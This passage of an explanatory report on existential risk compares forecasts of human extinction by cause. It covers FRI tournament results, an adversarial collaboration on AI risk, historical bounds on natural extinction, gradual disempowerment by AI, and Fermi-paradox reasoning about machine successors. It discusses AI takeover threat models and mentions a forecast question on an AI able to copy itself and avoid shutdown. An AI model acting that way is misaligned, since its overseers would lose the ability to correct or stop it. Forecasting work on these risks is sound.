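| Engineered pandemics | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.01% |
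| Natural pandemics | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear war | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.55% |
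| Nuclear war | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.074% |
| Climate change | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% |
| Supervolcanoes | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.0001% |
| All causes | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 16.7% |
| All causes | Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 6% |
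| All causes | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 1% |
| All causes | Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | 5% |

In November 2026, Kauk also asked 241 language models the question that the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. But 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating a mix of human opinions, and the similarity of their answers is little reason to trust the figure.

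### AI beside the other causes

Ord, the experts and the superforecasters all rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction or existential catastrophe, though their estimates range from 10 percent down to 0.38 percent. The ranking changes for smaller disasters. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 percent against 2.13 percent), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

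Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often each kind of catastrophe would end in extinction. The result is about 18 percent for AI catastrophes and 2 percent for nuclear ones. This fits the RAND team's conclusion that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors.

The number of survivors would depend largely on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite one team that expects more than 5 billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States, and another that expects much less smoke. The tournament's participants disagreed about the same models. More recent work on nuclear risk doesn't resolve this disagreement, because *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear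 Peace?* asked experts about a war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045, a little over a tenth of a percent of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about engineered pandemics. The experts' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters', but only seven biorisk experts answered that question after the tournament. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one assessment that extinction from an engineered germ is extremely unlikely, as well as Ord's estimate of one in 30. They also describe a 2024 warning from leading biologists about "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could infect plants and animals as well as people.

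No comparable set of forecasts exists for climate change. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, while other researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Both could be right, since climate change might do most of its damage by weakening societies that then face another threat.

Natural disasters are the least likely cause of extinction. Astronomers have tracked about 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and Ord puts the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. The asteroid that struck when the dinosaurs died out was ten kilometres wide. Eruptions on the scale of Toba, the Indonesian volcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, may happen anywhere from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million, but volcanologists doubt that one alone could kill everyone.

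The rows in the table also overlap. If an AI system designed a germ and someone released it, forecasters could count the result under AI, engineered pandemics or both. Members of FRI's 2026 panel disagreed about this overlap, and some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

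### How the past limits natural risk

Natural extinction is the only kind for which history provides a firm limit. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

P = e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about one in ten. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

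| Yearly risk | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 0.00006% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 79% |

The third rate comes from the longer record of the genus *Homo*, which goes back about 2 million years. If every species in the genus faced the same yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, a species would have had about a one in ten chance of leaving survivors for that long.

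The calculation does not need a list of dangers, so it covers natural causes that nobody has thought of, as well as slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that many species died out through gradual environmental change or competition with other species, without any sudden disaster.

Only a species that has survived can estimate its extinction risk from its own record, so the record might make the risk look lower than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction were very likely, most of the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, and would have a short history behind them rather than a long one like ours. In the simplest model, allowing for the bias raises the stricter limit by only about a fifth. The record would be worthless as evidence only if science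 always took nearly the same long time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

None of this applies to dangers that people have created. The formula assumes that today's risk is no higher than it was for most of those 200,000 years, when there were no nuclear weapons. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, but it would have had a one in ten chance of doing so even if they carried a 2.8 percent risk of extinction every year. At that rate, its chance of surviving another century would be about 6 percent. The four years since ChatGPT's release are even weaker evidence of low risk. Humanity has not yet lived with machines that could run an economy without people, so t is zero for them. That makes P equal to 1 whatever the risk, so surviving until now is no evidence that such machines are safe.

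The limit may understate the risk even from natural dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilization is vulnerable to old threats in ways that earlier societies weren't. For example, a volcanic winter could now cut off power supplies, which Stone Age people didn't depend on. But far more people now live in far more places, so these weaknesses matter more for the collapse of civilization than for extinction.

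### Why experts and superforecasters stayed apart

After four months of argument in the tournament, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical worried expert for 31.

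Neither group changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said that even these changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard.

Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well societies would respond. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

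Sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried experts thought of the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried experts were more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future. The arithmetic in the first section supports the sceptics on this point, because five claims can each be likely and still be unlikely to all be true. But one reader of the full report points out that the worried experts saw survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right.

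Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they identified was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected one of their top questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. Demonstrations mattered most to the sceptics, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so the same news might not reduce their disagreement.

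Selection probably contributed as well, because people who already feared extinction were more likely to become experts on it. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In the wider field, however, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic concepts of AI safety, so a low estimate from one of them doesn't always mean that they considered the arguments and rejected them.

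By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6 percent. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well on these short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly.

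The superforecasters' surprise about AI is still a reason to raise their figure. After the tournament, FRI asked them and the experts to assume that AGI, which it defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. Progress since 2022 makes that assumption much more likely to be true. But the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so learning that powerful AI was coming would not have ended the disagreement.

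### What the questions leave out

Most of these estimates stop at 2100. That is reasonable for a nuclear war, which could kill most of its victims within a few years, but it excludes some kinds of slow extinction. Even if every woman had only one child from now on, millions of people would be alive in 2300. A forecaster who was certain that humanity would die out this way should still give it a probability of zero by 2100.

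People could also lose control this century and die out in the next. Suppose AI has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone before 2100. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that people survive the century but lose control during it, in which case they have a 10 percent chance of dying out later. The total risk of extinction is then 5 percent, but a perfectly informed forecaster asked about extinction before 2100 would answer 3 percent.

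Estimates are higher over longer horizons. When FRI moved the date from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose from 1 to 3 percent and the experts' from 6 to 7 percent. The superforecasters therefore placed most of the risk after 2100, while the experts placed most of it before then. The question covered any cause, so some of the increase may be unrelated to AI.

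The threshold of 5,000 people leaves out replacement. If machines ran the world and kept 10,000 people in a reserve, that would count as survival in the tournament. FRI's 2026 question about a tenth of humanity dying within five years has the same limitation, since people could lose all their influence without anyone dying early.

The researchers' survey combines disempowerment with extinction in a single question. Someone who gives permanent disempowerment a 20 percent chance and thinks extinction is almost impossible would give the same answer as someone who thinks the reverse. The question also doesn't specify how fast either would happen, so the 5 percent median could include any mixture of sudden takeovers and gradual loss of control. The wording and the audience matter too. When people at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question, their median was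 in the 40 to 60 percent range.

### Clues about the gradual path

None of these surveys or tournaments included a question about the probability of extinction through gradual disempowerment alone. The closest figures come from the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, which is nearly the definition of replacement. The median date was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

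Both groups therefore expected replacement eventually, though their dates differed by four centuries. So replacement was much less controversial than extinction, at least among these 22 people. Neither group predicted that people would be badly off afterwards.

The two groups were closer still on harm over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. If the sceptics' risk were the same in every century, it would be about 3.5 percent per century, roughly 30 times what they gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The two estimates cover different events, and the participants were modest about forecasts for such distant times. Still, these sceptics, most of them superforecasters, thought the danger from AI was serious in the long run, which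 is relevant to anyone who dismisses the danger in this century because superforecasters do.

Individual guesses about the gradual path vary even more. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that it is a tenth as likely as misaligned AI. Someone who accepts this and puts misaligned AI at 3 percent would put the gradual path at about 0.3 percent. Duvenaud's 70 to 80 percent for doom covers several paths, so it can't be meaningfully averaged with that figure.

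In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how likely various AI harms were to become catastrophic. Even with practical countermeasures, the experts put the chance above 10 percent for inequality and unemployment, and also for the concentration of power. Gradual disempowerment would begin with these kinds of loss, although the experts were not forecasting extinction.

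Eight of the ten largest economies are democracies. The median expert on FRI's 2026 panel sees about a 25 percent chance that at least two of them will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Authoritarian rule would still leave some humans in charge, but it would remove the votes that most plans for protecting people without jobs depend on.

The median expert on the panel also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which would be a form of resistance. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count, because the models were already public. It does suggest that governments can act quickly when they see a threat to security, though they might not see a slow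 loss of influence as one.

Kauk had language models choose among four causes of an AI catastrophe. They chose a loss of control over AI in 88 percent of answers and a competitive race in 10 percent. The race category included companies automating work until people depended on AI, and selection among AI systems displacing humanity. But it also included automated warfare, so the 10 percent can't be counted as support for gradual extinction or replacement.

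### The silent sky

Astronomy provides another kind of evidence. The galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, yet nobody has found a sign of another civilization. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilization that spreads through space. If the filter lies mostly ahead of humanity, nearly every civilization at our stage must soon fail. Some writers, including the astronomer Michael Garrett in 2024, have suggested that AI could be the reason.

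Replacement by AI is a poor explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilizations, because the machines that replaced them would still be there. Machines would tolerate long journeys better than living things, and competition among them could push them outwards, as Moravec expected. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, they could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Stopping at each star to build more machines would take longer, but the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so there has been enough time. Machines that used most of the light of many stars would also give off waste heat that telescopes could detect.

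Suppose that ten civilizations reached our stage before us and machines replaced all of them. If each set of machines had an even chance of becoming visible from Earth, the chance of seeing none would be 1 in 1,024. If all ten civilizations had instead died out and left nothing behind, we would certainly see none. Seeing none would therefore favour extinction without successors over replacement by about a thousand to one. It would fit well with a plague that struck while machines still needed human technicians, or with a population that dwindled through low birth rates before it had built machines able to carry on alone.

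The lack of any sign of alien machines is weak evidence about what will happen on Earth. Life or intelligence may almost never arise, in which case there were no earlier civilizations for machines to replace, and we would see no sign of them whether or not machines will replace us. Machines might also stay near home, hide, or die out soon after their makers. And if expanding machines had reached Earth long ago, humans might never have evolved, so people would find their own neighbourhood empty even if such machines were fairly common elsewhere. Searches of distant galaxies partly avoid this problem, because light from a civilization there could reach Earth long before its machines did.
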